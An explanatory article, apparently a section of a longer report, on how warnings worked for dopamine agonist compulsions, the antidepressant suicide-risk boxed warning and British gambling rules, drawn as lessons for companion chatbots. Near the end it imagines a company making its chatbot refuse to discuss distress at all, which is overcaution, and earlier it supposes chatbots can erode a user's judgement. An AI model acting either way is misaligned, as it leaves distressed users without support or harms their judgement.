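Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system that helps control movement, and dopamine agonists compensate for the missing dopamine by acting on the same receptors. But the drugs also reach another part of the brain, where dopamine helps people weigh rewards against risks. The consumer group Public Citizen reviewed more than 80 studies for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to its *Petition to the FDA on Dopamine Agonist Drugs* (2016), the drugs probably overstimulate D3 dopamine receptors. These receptors are plentiful in a region that processes rewards, and pramipexole and ropinirole bind to them most strongly.

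In one of the studies, researchers tested people with early-onset Parkinson's before and after they started one of these two drugs. On the drug, patients sought more novelty and responded more to rewards and less to punishments. Someone in that state would still enjoy a win at the casino but might learn less from the losses. Public Citizen also quotes the case of a 52-year-old man who, five months after starting pramipexole, was gambling every day, sometimes for 36 hours at a stretch. His wife called it "completely out of character for him". He lost $15,000, and the compulsion disappeared within weeks after he stopped taking the drug.

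The dose can also increase over time. In the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* (March 2025), many of the women interviewed said that long-term use had made their restless legs worse. Their doctors then raised the dose, and the compulsions increased with it.

### How researchers found the effect

Doctors began publishing case reports about older dopamine agonists in the 1980s. The FDA approved pramipexole in 1997 after a programme of randomised trials, but such trials were poorly suited to detecting compulsions. Public Citizen could find no randomised trial longer than 33 weeks that reported them, whereas some studies found a median delay of 21 to 49 months before they began. Other studies found that most cases began within the first year or soon after a dose increase, so the riskiest period remains uncertain. By comparison, the longest of the chatbot trials described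 earlier lasted six weeks. Few of the drug trial teams asked about gambling. For some drugs, the manufacturer later searched its records for words such as "gambling" and "compulsive", but this could find only what somebody had thought to report.

Stronger signs of a link to gambling came after approval. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, researchers at the Muhammad Ali Parkinson's Research Center reported in 2003 that eight of 529 patients on Mirapex had developed gambling addictions. Mayo Clinic researchers described 11 cases in 2005.

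The FDA also collects reports of suspected side effects. Analysts cannot use these reports to calculate how common a side effect is, because people don't file them when a drug causes no trouble. Instead, they compare how often a complaint appears in reports about different drugs. In data up to 2007, pathological gambling appeared in 170 of 2,345 reports about dopamine agonists (7.2 per cent) and in 14 of 251,817 reports about other drugs (0.0056 per cent). Analysts usually consider a ratio of 2 worth investigating, and here it was about 1,300. This does not mean that patients taking dopamine agonists were 1,300 times more likely to gamble, because people rarely think to blame other drugs for gambling, but chance could not explain a ratio that large.

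For the DOMINION study, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 people with Parkinson's at 46 clinics in the US and Canada to measure how common impulse control disorders were. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a manufacturer supported the work, and the researchers chose patients at random from those attending scheduled appointments. The rates below come from Public Citizen and the medical news site MDedge.

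| Disorder at the time of the interview | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs caused about 60 per cent of the disorders among people taking them ((17.1 − 6.9) ÷ 17.1), and the other 40 per cent would have occurred anyway. For gambling alone, the drugs' share is 54 per cent. On these figures alone, the drug is only slightly more likely than not to be the cause of any one patient's gambling. DOMINION also assessed patients at only one point in time, so it cannot establish whether the pills or the gambling came first.

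Better evidence comes from patients who stop the drug. In a study of 15 patients with these disorders, everyone who stopped had recovered by follow-up, and everyone who reduced the dose had recovered at least partly. Of the three who stayed on the same dose, one recovered fully, one partly and one not at all. The study is very small, but its results fit many individual reports, such as that of the 52-year-old gambler. However, some patients' compulsions have continued after they stopped the drug.

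Researchers who followed patients over time found that the risk accumulates. In a study of 46 people taking dopamine agonists, 18 developed a new disorder, or about one case for every 100 patient-months. If the chance is a constant 1 per cent each month, the formula applied to Ines gives a risk of 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12) after a year and 38 per cent (1 − 0.99^48) after four years. With so few patients, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

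*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports rates close to DOMINION's among 470 patients in Luxembourg. Impulse control disorders affected 15.4 per cent of patients taking the drugs and 6.9 per cent of those not taking them. Among the patients followed for two years, the rate rose in those taking the drugs. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that in the two-year ICARUS study, which also counted related behaviours, 26.5 to 29.3 per cent of people with Parkinson's had a problem at any one time.

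### How the warning reached the label

A US drug label is a long document written mainly for doctors. The FDA approves it along with the drug, based on the company's trials. The label has several levels of warning, the lowest of which is a list of reported side effects. A harm belongs under "Warnings and Precautions" if there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if this isn't proven. A boxed warning, the most prominent kind, is for serious harms that could affect whether a doctor should prescribe the drug, or that careful use can prevent or reduce. Antidepressants carry one about suicidal thoughts in young people.

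The FDA can also require a Medication Guide, a leaflet that pharmacists hand to patients, for instance when the information could affect a patient's decision to keep taking the drug. It can go further and impose a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", which may involve letters to doctors or limits on who can get the drug. For example, US pharmacies can dispense isotretinoin, an acne treatment that causes birth defects, only to patients enrolled in a dedicated programme.

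Drug labels change as evidence comes in. After a drug is approved, its maker must pass on reports of side effects to the FDA. The agency can require new wording when it learns something new about the drug's safety, a power described in its *Safety Labeling Change Orders*. The company must then propose a change or explain why it disagrees.

Warnings about compulsive behaviour on dopamine agonists took a long time to appear. The Mirapex label had no information about it until 2005, eight years after the drug's approval and two years after the study of 529 patients. GSK, which makes ropinirole, had a report in 2003 that linked the drug to "deviant" sexual behaviour, including one patient's sexual assault on a child. Patients who later sued said GSK put no warning in its product literature until March 2007. GSK told the BBC that it had shared the research with health authorities and that the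 findings had informed later updates. The label that the FDA (2010) approved for long-acting Mirapex listed compulsive behaviours under their own heading in Warnings and Precautions.

In 2016 Public Citizen asked the FDA for stronger warnings, including a boxed warning, Medication Guides and letters to doctors. It objected that even the Mirapex label, one of the strongest, described the evidence as case reports and a single cross-sectional study. After nearly three years without a substantive answer, Public Citizen sued. The FDA then refused all three requests, Sleep Review reported in 2019. It did require the makers of Mirapex, Requip and Neupro to state that people taking the drugs for restless legs could also develop the disorders, according to FDAnews' *FDA Grants Petition for Amended Labeling of Dopamine Agonist Drugs* (2019). A boxed warning might have deterred some patients whom the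 drugs help to walk or sleep, so the refusal was not obviously a mistake. But it left the US without a mandatory leaflet about a side effect that patients are bad at spotting.

### Asking someone other than the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, US courts usually let a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risk against the benefit, and controls access to the drug. If the doctor receives an adequate warning and fails to pass it on, the patient generally has a claim against the doctor but not the company.

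Mirapex's makers warn on its label that "patients may not recognize these behaviors as abnormal", so prescribers should "specifically ask patients or their caregivers" about new urges to gamble, spend or have sex. If such urges appear, the doctor should consider reducing the dose or stopping the drug. The counselling advice in a copy of the long-acting version's label on the site MedPath begins "Alert patients and their caregivers", which involves the family before any problems appear.

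There is good evidence for asking patients directly about compulsive symptoms. In one study that Public Citizen cites, only 12 per cent of patients with known disorders mentioned their symptoms unprompted. In another, 9.3 per cent of patients reported symptoms when researchers screened them, but only 2.3 per cent of a matched group had symptoms noted in their medical records. An FDA reviewer criticised the Mirapex trials for questioning only the patients, because people with compulsive behaviour, in the reviewer's experience, have "very little sense that it is aberrant". The reviewer added that such behaviour commonly comes to light through a spouse or partner or, with sexual compulsions, the police.

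Patients lack insight in different ways, and a warning helps some more than others. Claire, who took ropinirole for restless legs, told the BBC that she used to leave home in the early hours to look for sex with strangers. Part of her knew it was wrong, but she took years to connect it with the pills. Emma lost tens of thousands of pounds to gambling and made the connection only after reading media reports, according to the Daily Ittefaq (2026). Both women knew something was wrong but not what was causing it, and they could have learned the cause from a specific message, even at a late stage. If Ines knew in September that she was in trouble but not why, a warning might still help her.

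A leaflet about abnormal urges would have meant little to one man whose case Public Citizen describes, because he did not think his urges were abnormal. His wife told doctors that after his pramipexole dose was raised, he began making sexual requests he had never made in more than 40 years of marriage. He first denied that anything was abnormal, then said that he had secretly wanted these things since he was young and now felt less ashamed of them. He may have been right about his younger self, but it took his wife to compare him with the man he had been.

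Observers also miss signs of the side effect. A carer has to know about it and be willing to raise it, and some patients hide their gambling even when asked. Doctors treated several patients for what they thought was a new psychiatric illness, but the treatment failed until the patients stopped taking the dopamine agonist. Sue, another BBC interviewee, whose debts reached £80,000, says she mentioned her recent gambling when a doctor prescribed her a second drug of this kind but still received no warning.

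### Lawsuits and the date of the warning

Gary Charbonneau began taking Mirapex in 1997 and became a compulsive gambler in 2002, three years before the label mentioned the problem. His was the first of several hundred cases about Mirapex and gambling to reach trial, according to *Mirapex Gambler Wins $8M In Court* (Fuchs, 2008). A federal jury awarded him $8.2 million against the drug's makers, Boehringer Ingelheim and Pfizer. Most of the award was punitive damages, and his gambling losses were about $200,000.

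The companies argued that the FDA had not asked them to change the label. They also pointed out that Charbonneau's gambling started years after he began treatment and continued long after treatment ended. The late start is weak evidence for the companies because these disorders can take a long time to appear. The persistence is stronger evidence for them, although some other patients did not recover either.

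Overlawyered's *Mirapex jackpot justice* (2008), a blog post critical of the verdict, also objects that Charbonneau had gambled before, with some substantial wins, and that his doctor kept prescribing Mirapex after the label changed. The continued prescriptions weaken his case under the learned intermediary rule because they suggest that an earlier warning to the doctor would have changed nothing. But a doctor who had known of the risk in 2002 might have asked about gambling before the losses mounted. A doctor may also keep prescribing because nobody has mentioned that the patient gambles. The post predicted that the trial judge would cut the award substantially, and courts often reduce or overturn jury verdicts of this size.

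In 2012, a federal appeals court held that another Mirapex plaintiff had sued too late because he had known of a possible link between the drug and his behaviour for more than two years. Venable (2012), the law firm that defended Boehringer, reported the decision. Information about a side effect can therefore start the deadline for suing as well as prevent harm. That is fair to a patient who has recovered, but harder on one whose judgement the compulsion still affects.

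As in the Mirapex litigation, the timing of warnings was at issue in a class action that four people with Parkinson's brought against GSK in 2011. They argued that medical studies had established the link by 2000, seven years before the company's first warning. GSK settled but denied liability. A French court awarded damages to a man who said ropinirole had given him compulsive sexual urges.

Once a drug's label carries an adequate warning, patients who were never told of the risk have to bring any claim against their doctors. In a case reported by Medical Brief, a court found that a doctor should have warned a patient about impulse control disorders. The patient's expert testified that such warnings were mandatory by 2010. The court accepted that a warning would have led to further discussion, and that the doctor would then have recommended reducing or stopping the drug.

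### British leaflets and patients who say nobody warned them

British patients should be better informed than American ones, because their medicine normally comes with a patient leaflet. In 2016, Public Citizen found that American companies voluntarily supplied patient leaflets for some dopamine agonists, and that the leaflets covering compulsions mentioned them in the middle of a long list. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has advised doctors since 2007 to warn everyone who takes these or related drugs. The standard set by NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, is that people with Parkinson's should get this information when they start treatment and at least once a year afterwards.

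A yearly conversation suits a slow effect far better than a single notice at the start, but only if it happens. In a 2025 audit, one in four people with Parkinson's on these medicines had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the previous year, according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson’s*. Some doctors may have had the conversation without recording it.

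All 20 women who spoke to the BBC in 2025 about taking the drugs for restless legs said their doctors had not told them about the potentially serious side effects. They are not a representative sample, and people can forget a warning that seemed irrelevant when they heard it. GSK replied that ropinirole had been prescribed for more than 17 million treatments, was effective, and had side effects "clearly stated in the prescribing information". Claire agrees that it worked very well at first. Guy Leschziner, a consultant neurologist, told the BBC that the drugs still have an important role but that companies, health authorities and doctors need to warn patients better.

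Part of the dispute is about how specific leaflets should be. The ropinirole leaflet mentions changes in sexual interest five times, almost always as an increase. Valerie Voon, a professor of neuropsychiatry at Cambridge, wants an explicit warning about risky sexual behaviour. The MHRA answers that urges vary and that the leaflet has a general warning about harmful activities. Voon's case seems stronger for patients who cannot see the problem themselves, since someone whose desires have changed in kind may not recognise the change in a warning about a higher sex drive.

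The leaflets also gave outdated frequencies. An early MHRA notice, *Dopamine agonists*, described gambling and hypersexuality as possibly "rare class effects", meaning rare effects of the whole group of drugs. In 2026, leaflets still implied that fewer than 1 in 100 patients had such problems. After a BBC investigation challenged this, the MHRA confirmed that it would change the wording to "common", which by convention means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. DOMINION, published in 2010, found a difference of ten percentage points between users and non-users, which is at the top of that range.

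The MHRA is now reviewing the warnings for eight dopamine agonists. It is also considering whether patients need more information when they are prescribed these drugs, according to NR Times' *Health officials to investigate potential link between Parkinson’s drugs and addiction issues* (2026). Better wording will help only patients who read it, and PIF, a British health information organisation, cites research in which half of people had concerns about how readable medicine leaflets are.

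### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

Ines has no prescriber who checked her history before she started or who will ask at a yearly appointment how she is getting on with her sister. The learned intermediary rule doesn't obviously apply to her, so any warning from the company has to reach her directly.

Unlike dopamine agonists, companion chatbots did not have to pass approval trials. The drug trials were too short, and researchers asked too few questions, but the trials provided a comparison with a placebo and a list of known benefits to weigh against the risks. A regulator writing a label for a companion chatbot would start with much less evidence.

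Dose is also harder to define for chatbots. Researchers could compare patients on high and low doses of pramipexole because a milligram is the same for everyone. Twenty minutes with a chatbot may be spent on a spreadsheet or on arguing about whether one's manager is a spy, and the company can change the product overnight. Researchers could still ask heavy users to stop for a month and see whether they recover, much as doctors do with the drugs. But a gradual loss of judgement is much harder to measure than gambling debts, which show up on a bank statement.

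Unlike a drug maker, a chatbot company could ask Ines about changes in her life, or notice them. But telling someone else what it noticed would raise privacy questions that a doctor can usually avoid by talking to a patient and spouse together. The Mirapex warning also relies on a caregiver who sees the patient often enough to spot a change, and some people start using a companion chatbot because they have nobody like that.

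## The suicide-risk warning on antidepressants

A boxed warning on dopamine agonists might have put off patients who needed the drugs to walk or sleep. The FDA took that risk with antidepressants in 2004, when it ordered a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. Researchers have argued since about whether the warning protected young people or led to some of their deaths. The suspected harm tends to come early in treatment, so it is not cumulative. But the dispute is relevant to any warning about a product that may affect the mind, because people can respond by giving up something that helps them.

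### What the trials found

In October 2002, the British television programme Panorama aired a documentary claiming that paroxetine (sold as Paxil or Seroxat) drove some people to self-harm or suicide. *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026), an opinion piece in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that about 4.5 million people watched. The FDA asked paroxetine's manufacturer for its trial data, and later requested the same from the makers of other antidepressants used in children.

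The agency pooled 24 trials in which about 4,600 children and adolescents took an antidepressant or a placebo for 4 to 16 weeks. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4 per cent of those on a drug and 2 per cent of those on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk by an estimated 1.95 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

Khan and colleagues write that the data failed to reach statistical significance. All but one of the individual trials did fall short, but the pooled result is significant, since its interval lies entirely above 1. Researchers pool trials because a single small trial can easily miss a doubling of something rare.

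The absence of suicides in the trials is weak evidence that antidepressants do not cause them. If half of the patients, or 2,291, took a drug that caused one suicide per 1,000 people, the chance of no such death would be 0.999^2,291, or about 10 per cent. The trials therefore did not establish whether antidepressants cause suicides, prevent them or do neither. They showed only that some young people had more suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the first months.

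### What the warning told people to do

In October 2004, the FDA directed manufacturers to add the boxed warning and announced a Medication Guide for patients (*Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*, 2004). An early version of the box, on the antidepressant Wellbutrin, included the 4 and 2 per cent figures. It also included instructions for prescribers to balance the risk against the patient's clinical need, watch closely for worsening mood, suicidal thoughts or unusual behaviour, and tell families to do the same.

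In *FDA Announcement on Black Box Warning Label for Antidepressants Used With Children* (2004), the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American patient and family organisation, objected that the box left out the danger of untreated depression, which the FDA's press release had acknowledged. A parent who read only the box would not have learned that leaving a child untreated was also risky.

The FDA partly answered this objection in May 2007, when it proposed extending the warning to people aged 18 to 24. According to the FDA's *New Warnings Proposed for Antidepressants*, the new wording would stress that depression and certain other psychiatric disorders are the most important causes of suicide. It would also state that the trials showed no increased risk in people over 24 and a lower risk in those 65 and older. Psychiatric News' *Suicidality Warning to Be Extended to Young Adults* reports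 that the extension was based on data from 77,000 adults. The drugs were associated with 5 extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 patients aged 18 to 24, compared with 14 per 1,000 in the younger group.

The warning focuses on the first months of treatment partly because the trials covered only that period. The FDA also gave a clinical reason in a reply to Khan and colleagues. When a depressed patient gets worse soon after starting a drug, the obvious explanation is that the depression has not yet lifted. A doctor who believes this may wait or raise the dose, which would make things worse if the drug is the cause. The FDA described the boxed warning as an alert to this "counterintuitive and clinically dangerous possibility". A dose change creates the same ambiguity, so Britain's MHRA tells doctors to discuss the risk then too.

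Patients could easily make the same mistake, because someone with depression already has an explanation for feeling worse. The warning helps them and their families consider the drug as a possible cause, much as a specific message could have helped Claire and Emma connect their behaviour with their pills.

### Prescribing, diagnosis and monitoring

With its warnings, the FDA wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Only one of the 11 had measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no increase. The reviewers urged caution about drawing conclusions from so little research, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

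The studies gave much more evidence that care declined. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40 per cent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 per cent, The Hospitalist reports. Khan and colleagues say diagnoses of major depression also fell sharply, and they blame doctors' fear of being sued. If a teenager attempted suicide, a doctor who had prescribed an antidepressant would have to explain disregarding a boxed warning, while a doctor who had not could cite the warning in their defence. This motive is plausible, though the fall in diagnoses does not prove it.

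*Duty to Warn*, a 2020 defence of the warning, interprets the same period more favourably. It cites research in which young people newly diagnosed with depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy after the warning, and evidence that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. On this view, doctors became more careful for a time, as the FDA had intended.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the share of diagnosed patients who receive therapy can rise while the number who receive it falls. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 young people before a warning and 40 per cent of them, or 400, get therapy. If doctors diagnose only 700 after the warning and half of them get therapy, the share has risen but the number has dropped to 350. A study of diagnosed patients would miss the 300 who went undiagnosed.

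Publicity may also have mattered more than the label. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* examines the use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, in the Netherlands and the UK from 2000 to 2010. Changes in use coincided with heavy media coverage of the warnings and were larger among children and young adults. The changes were temporary, and SSRI use doubled over the decade. The study does not establish that the coverage caused the changes.

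### The disputed rise in suicide attempts

The most cited evidence that the warning did harm is *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, BMJ, 2014). The study used insurance records from 2000 to 2010 for about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults in 11 American health plans. Its method, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. If antidepressant use had been rising by 5 per cent a year and then stayed level, the method would count the missing growth as a decline.

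| Age group | Change in antidepressant use | Change in poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | −31% | +22% |
| Young adults | −24% | +34% |
| Older adults | −15% | No clear change |

These figures are differences from the expected level in the second year after the warnings. Lu and colleagues used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, which insurance records capture poorly. They found no change in deaths by suicide in any age group.

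Poisonings are an imperfect proxy for suicide attempts because they include accidents and recreational overdoses and leave out most other methods of self-harm. The drugs counted include tranquillisers and stimulants as well as antidepressants, so a rise in the misuse of tranquillisers or stimulants could look like a rise in suicide attempts. But when doctors prescribe fewer antidepressants, people have fewer at home to overdose on, which should have lowered the count.

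The older adults serve as a rough comparison group, because anything that made everyone more likely to take overdoses should have raised poisonings among them too. This comparison can't rule out a cause that affected only the young. Antidepressant use fell more among adolescents than among young adults, but young adults had the larger estimated rise in poisonings. This counts only slightly against the idea that less prescribing led to more poisonings, because the uncertainty around the two estimated rises overlaps.

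Soumerai and colleagues later studied deaths, using national records for people aged 10 to 24. According to Psychiatric News, in their 2020 study they compared 1990–2002 with 2005–2017, treating the two years between as a transition, and concluded that suicides had increased after the warnings. Khan and colleagues put the excess at 2,365 suicides among children and 3,593 among young adults. Any such figure depends on a projection of how many people would have died without the warning, which nobody can observe.

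The timing of the rise in youth suicides fits this argument poorly. Khan and colleagues point out that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, but the notes to their charts show that it fell until 2007 and then rose until 2021. The rate among 15- to 19-year-olds showed no significant trend until 2009, four years after the boxed warning appeared, and then rose until 2017. Among people aged 20 to 24, the rate was already rising in 2001. If antidepressant use had recovered within five years, as *Duty to Warn* maintains, a shortage of treatment is a poor explanation for a rise that continued through the following decade. These longer trends could still hide a brief jump in deaths around 2004 or 2005.

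All these studies compare populations over time, so they cannot show that the young people who died were those who had missed treatment. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, argue that opponents of the warning cited such studies misleadingly. Soumerai replies, in remarks quoted by Patient Care Online (2024), that the changes were sudden and simultaneous and that 14 years of research consistently found harm and no benefit. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that slow social trends explain everything, but it is more convincing for the fall in treatment, which many studies measured directly, than for the deaths.

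The case for the warning uses suicidal thoughts and behaviour as a proxy for suicide, and the case against it relies heavily on poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The evidence for the warning has the stronger design because it comes from trials that randomly assigned who took the drug. But those trials tested the drugs, and no regulator has run a randomised trial of the warning itself.

### Opposite responses in 2026

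Soumerai wants the FDA to move the boxed information to the label's routine warnings or remove it, and Khan and colleagues also want the box removed. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (October 2026), Pies and George Dawson concluded that antidepressants appear to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among younger people. Both findings could be true even if antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts in the short term. Pies and Dawson also corrected the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had told Congress that the box warns of "homicidal behavior", which it does not. His error illustrates how people can exaggerate a warning as they repeat it.

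Kennedy's department, HHS, published a plan in May 2026 to reduce psychiatric overprescribing. It calls for informed consent, regular reviews of risks and benefits, and help for patients who want to taper off drugs that aren't working, but it announces no change to the boxed warning. *Leading Psychiatric Organizations React to HHS Deprescribing Action Plan* (Kuntz, 2026) reports the American Psychiatric Association's concern that stigma, or stricter consent standards in psychiatry than in the rest of medicine, could keep people from treatment. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention added that stopping medication abruptly can cause a relapse and raise the risk of suicide.

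Britain is making its warnings more prominent. After patients and bereaved families questioned whether the existing leaflets were clear enough, MHRA (2026) announced a boxed warning inside the leaflets and a card in or on the medicine box. From 2027, patients will also get a separate leaflet on benefits and risks at their first appointment about antidepressants, and those already taking them will get it too. The regulator says its aim is "not to discourage use", and its accompanying advice, *Antidepressants* (2026), tells patients not to stop taking the drugs without speaking to a professional.

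Regulators can also withdraw a warning, so an early one is easier to justify when someone is gathering the evidence that could overturn it. In 2016, the FDA removed a boxed warning about serious psychiatric reactions to bupropion, the drug in Wellbutrin, after a large trial found no increase over placebo. Psychiatric News reports that in January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from a group of weight-loss drugs because a review had found no increased risk.

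### Warning too early or too late

A regulator that warns early may frighten people away from a product that would have helped them, but waiting for certainty leaves people uninformed in the meantime, as Mirapex's label did for its first eight years.

Suppose 100,000 people are considering a product that would seriously harm 500 of them and prevent equally serious harm to 1,000 others. A warning leads a random fifth of the 100,000 to avoid it. That spares 100 people the harm, but 200 others lose the protection. The warning may also lead doctors or relatives to watch the remaining users more closely and catch some problems in time.

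| Effect of the warning | Nobody watches more closely | Closer watching prevents 30% of the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by people who stay away | 100 | 100 |
| Harm avoided by closer watching | 0 | 120 |
| Harm from lost benefits | 200 | 200 |
| Overall result | 100 more people harmed | 20 fewer people harmed |

The warning's benefits equal its harms if closer monitoring prevents a quarter of the remaining harm. Without closer monitoring, the warning does good only if the product harms more people than it helps. Evidence on monitoring after 2004 is therefore very important, but unfortunately it comes from a single study.

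The example assumes that the warning deters people at random. A good warning would mostly deter those at highest risk, but a blunt one might deter people who are anxious or seriously depressed, who may need treatment most. A warning's wording and prominence can therefore matter as much as when it is issued. Soumerai's proposed routine warning would keep doctors informed with less risk of alarming families.

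People who turn to chatbots for support could face a similar problem. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot late at night because nobody else is awake might read a warning that it can damage her judgement, delete the chatbot and have no one to talk to. Or she might keep using it but feel ashamed, and hide it from the friend who could have noticed a change in her. A company that feared lawsuits might respond as some doctors allegedly did and have its chatbot refuse to discuss distress at all. The antidepressant case suggests these possibilities, but they are not findings about chatbot users.

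The comparison is also limited in a way that favours warnings. Regulators approved antidepressants, at least for adults, only after trials showed a benefit. The trials described earlier offer little comparable evidence for open-ended companion chatbots. Where a product does little good, people lose little if a warning puts them off. A company that argues a warning would deprive its users of help should therefore have to produce evidence that its product helps them.

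Such evidence would also have to show what users do instead of using the chatbot. If an alarming notice in January had led Ines to give up the chatbot and phone her sister, she would probably have lost nothing. But if the same notice led a housebound user with no relatives to give it up, that user could be worse off, even if the chatbot was only slightly better than having no one to talk to.

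## Gambling regulation in Great Britain: from warning messages to duties to intervene

In its boxed warning on antidepressants, the FDA asked doctors and families to watch young patients more closely, but there is little evidence that they did. Great Britain gives a similar job to gambling companies. Since 2022, rules have required online gambling firms to watch each customer for signs of harm and to intervene when they find them, even if the customer has not asked for help.

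Most people who gamble come to no harm. But according to the Behavioural Insights Team (2026), a British research company, more than 1.5 million people in the UK were at risk of gambling harm at the start of the decade. By then people could gamble online at any hour, but the main law dated from 2005, when most gambling happened in betting shops and casinos. Firms had mostly dealt with the risk by telling customers to be careful.

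### Warning messages

For years, the most common message was "When the fun stops, stop". It leaves the decision to customers but relies on them to notice that the fun has stopped, and someone chasing losses may not be asking themselves whether they are enjoying it.

*Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that tested the slogan on about 3,000 British adults who already gambled. The researchers randomly assigned participants to bet with or without the slogan on the screen. Participants bet with real money and kept whatever they didn't bet. In the second and third experiments, this money was a £3 bonus for an earlier task, according to slides by Newall (2020).

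| Experiment | People | Betting with the slogan, compared with no slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Football bets | 506 | Accepted 41.3% of the bets on offer, against 37.8%; chance could explain the gap |
| Online roulette | 1,500 | Bet 3.64% more of the available money with a yellow version; no credible difference with a black-and-white one |
| Football betting site | 1,003 | No credible difference |

The slogan did not reduce betting in any of the experiments. Newall's slides describe a trend towards "backfire", but the evidence that the slogan makes people bet more is weak, since even the roulette result has a 95 per cent interval that starts at zero. The first experiment is compatible with anything from a 7 per cent fall in the odds of accepting a bet to a 61 per cent rise, so a small benefit remains possible. The experiments also measured only one session of betting with small sums, so they would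 miss any effect on people who remembered the slogan weeks later. Still, a company that relied on the slogan had no good evidence that it protected anyone. An experiment on the industry's next slogan, "Take time to think", found no immediate benefit either.

Messages about a player's own gambling have worked somewhat better. McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, had 45 casual gamblers play a roulette game rigged so that everyone lost overall. Pop-ups about the player's own spending led to smaller bets than generic warnings did, and generic warnings worked no better than messages without a warning. However, the players were betting play money, which makes it easier to bet less.

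*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared 800,000 slot-machine sessions in which real gamblers were shown a simple pop-up with 800,000 in which they were shown a fuller one. The fuller message compared the player with other people and encouraged them to think about their own play. It roughly doubled the number who stopped, but very few people stopped after either message.

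A pop-up can also change one part of someone's gambling without affecting the rest. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a laboratory study in which a message slowed people's betting when they were losing but not when they were winning. The message did not reduce the average stake, which kept rising.

Other small laboratory studies tested reminders of spending limits that players had already chosen. According to *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, players who got a reminder were more likely to keep to their limit.

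The messages that worked mostly gave people a fact about their own play, such as the amount they had lost, or reminded them of a decision they had already made. They also appeared during play. A player can easily understand that they are £80 down, whereas "when the fun stops" requires them to judge their own state of mind. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a running total of losses. A company can count the hours someone has spent talking to a chatbot, and some laws on break reminders now use that count, but nobody has a similar measure of how much the person's judgement has declined.

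In 2023 Australia made online betting companies replace "Gamble responsibly" with blunter lines such as "Chances are you're about to lose". There was good reason to drop the old slogan. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* cites many studies in which gamblers largely ignored generic slogans, especially on signs in venues, and warns that some messages backfire when they reach the wrong people. Clearer wording does help people understand the odds. In one experiment, 66.5 per cent of gamblers understood a label showing how much a game keeps on average, but only 45.6 per cent understood one showing how much it pays back. But people can understand the odds and still keep betting. The national change of slogan is also hard to evaluate, because no group of Australian betting companies kept the old one for comparison.

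Researchers at the University of Bristol studied messages that encourage people to reflect on their gambling. Participants had little intention of ringing a helpline, and the researchers suggest that such messages should say more about how people can spot signs of harm in their own gambling. They also found only one message, an Australian video, that directly addressed people affected by someone else's gambling. That seems like a missed opportunity, because the Parkinson's cases suggest that a spouse may notice a change long before the patient does.

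### Limits that people set in advance

Gamblers can also make decisions while they are thinking clearly and have the company enforce them later. A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into an account over a day, week or month. A time-out blocks the account for a short period. Self-exclusion goes further, because the customer asks the company to refuse them even if they later change their mind.

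GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, lets people exclude themselves from all licensed sites at once for at least six months. Every licensed online firm has had to take part since 2020. By 2025, more than half a million people had registered, a large number compared with the 1.5 million at risk, though it includes people whose exclusions have ended. The scheme does not cover betting shops or unlicensed sites.

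The benefit of self-exclusion is hard to measure because people who register have already recognised a problem and decided to act, and some of them would have cut down anyway. A fair test would offer help with registering to a randomly chosen group of gamblers. For deposit limits, the laboratory studies of reminders suggest that people can stick to a limit when prompted, but they don't show that customers choose sensible limits.

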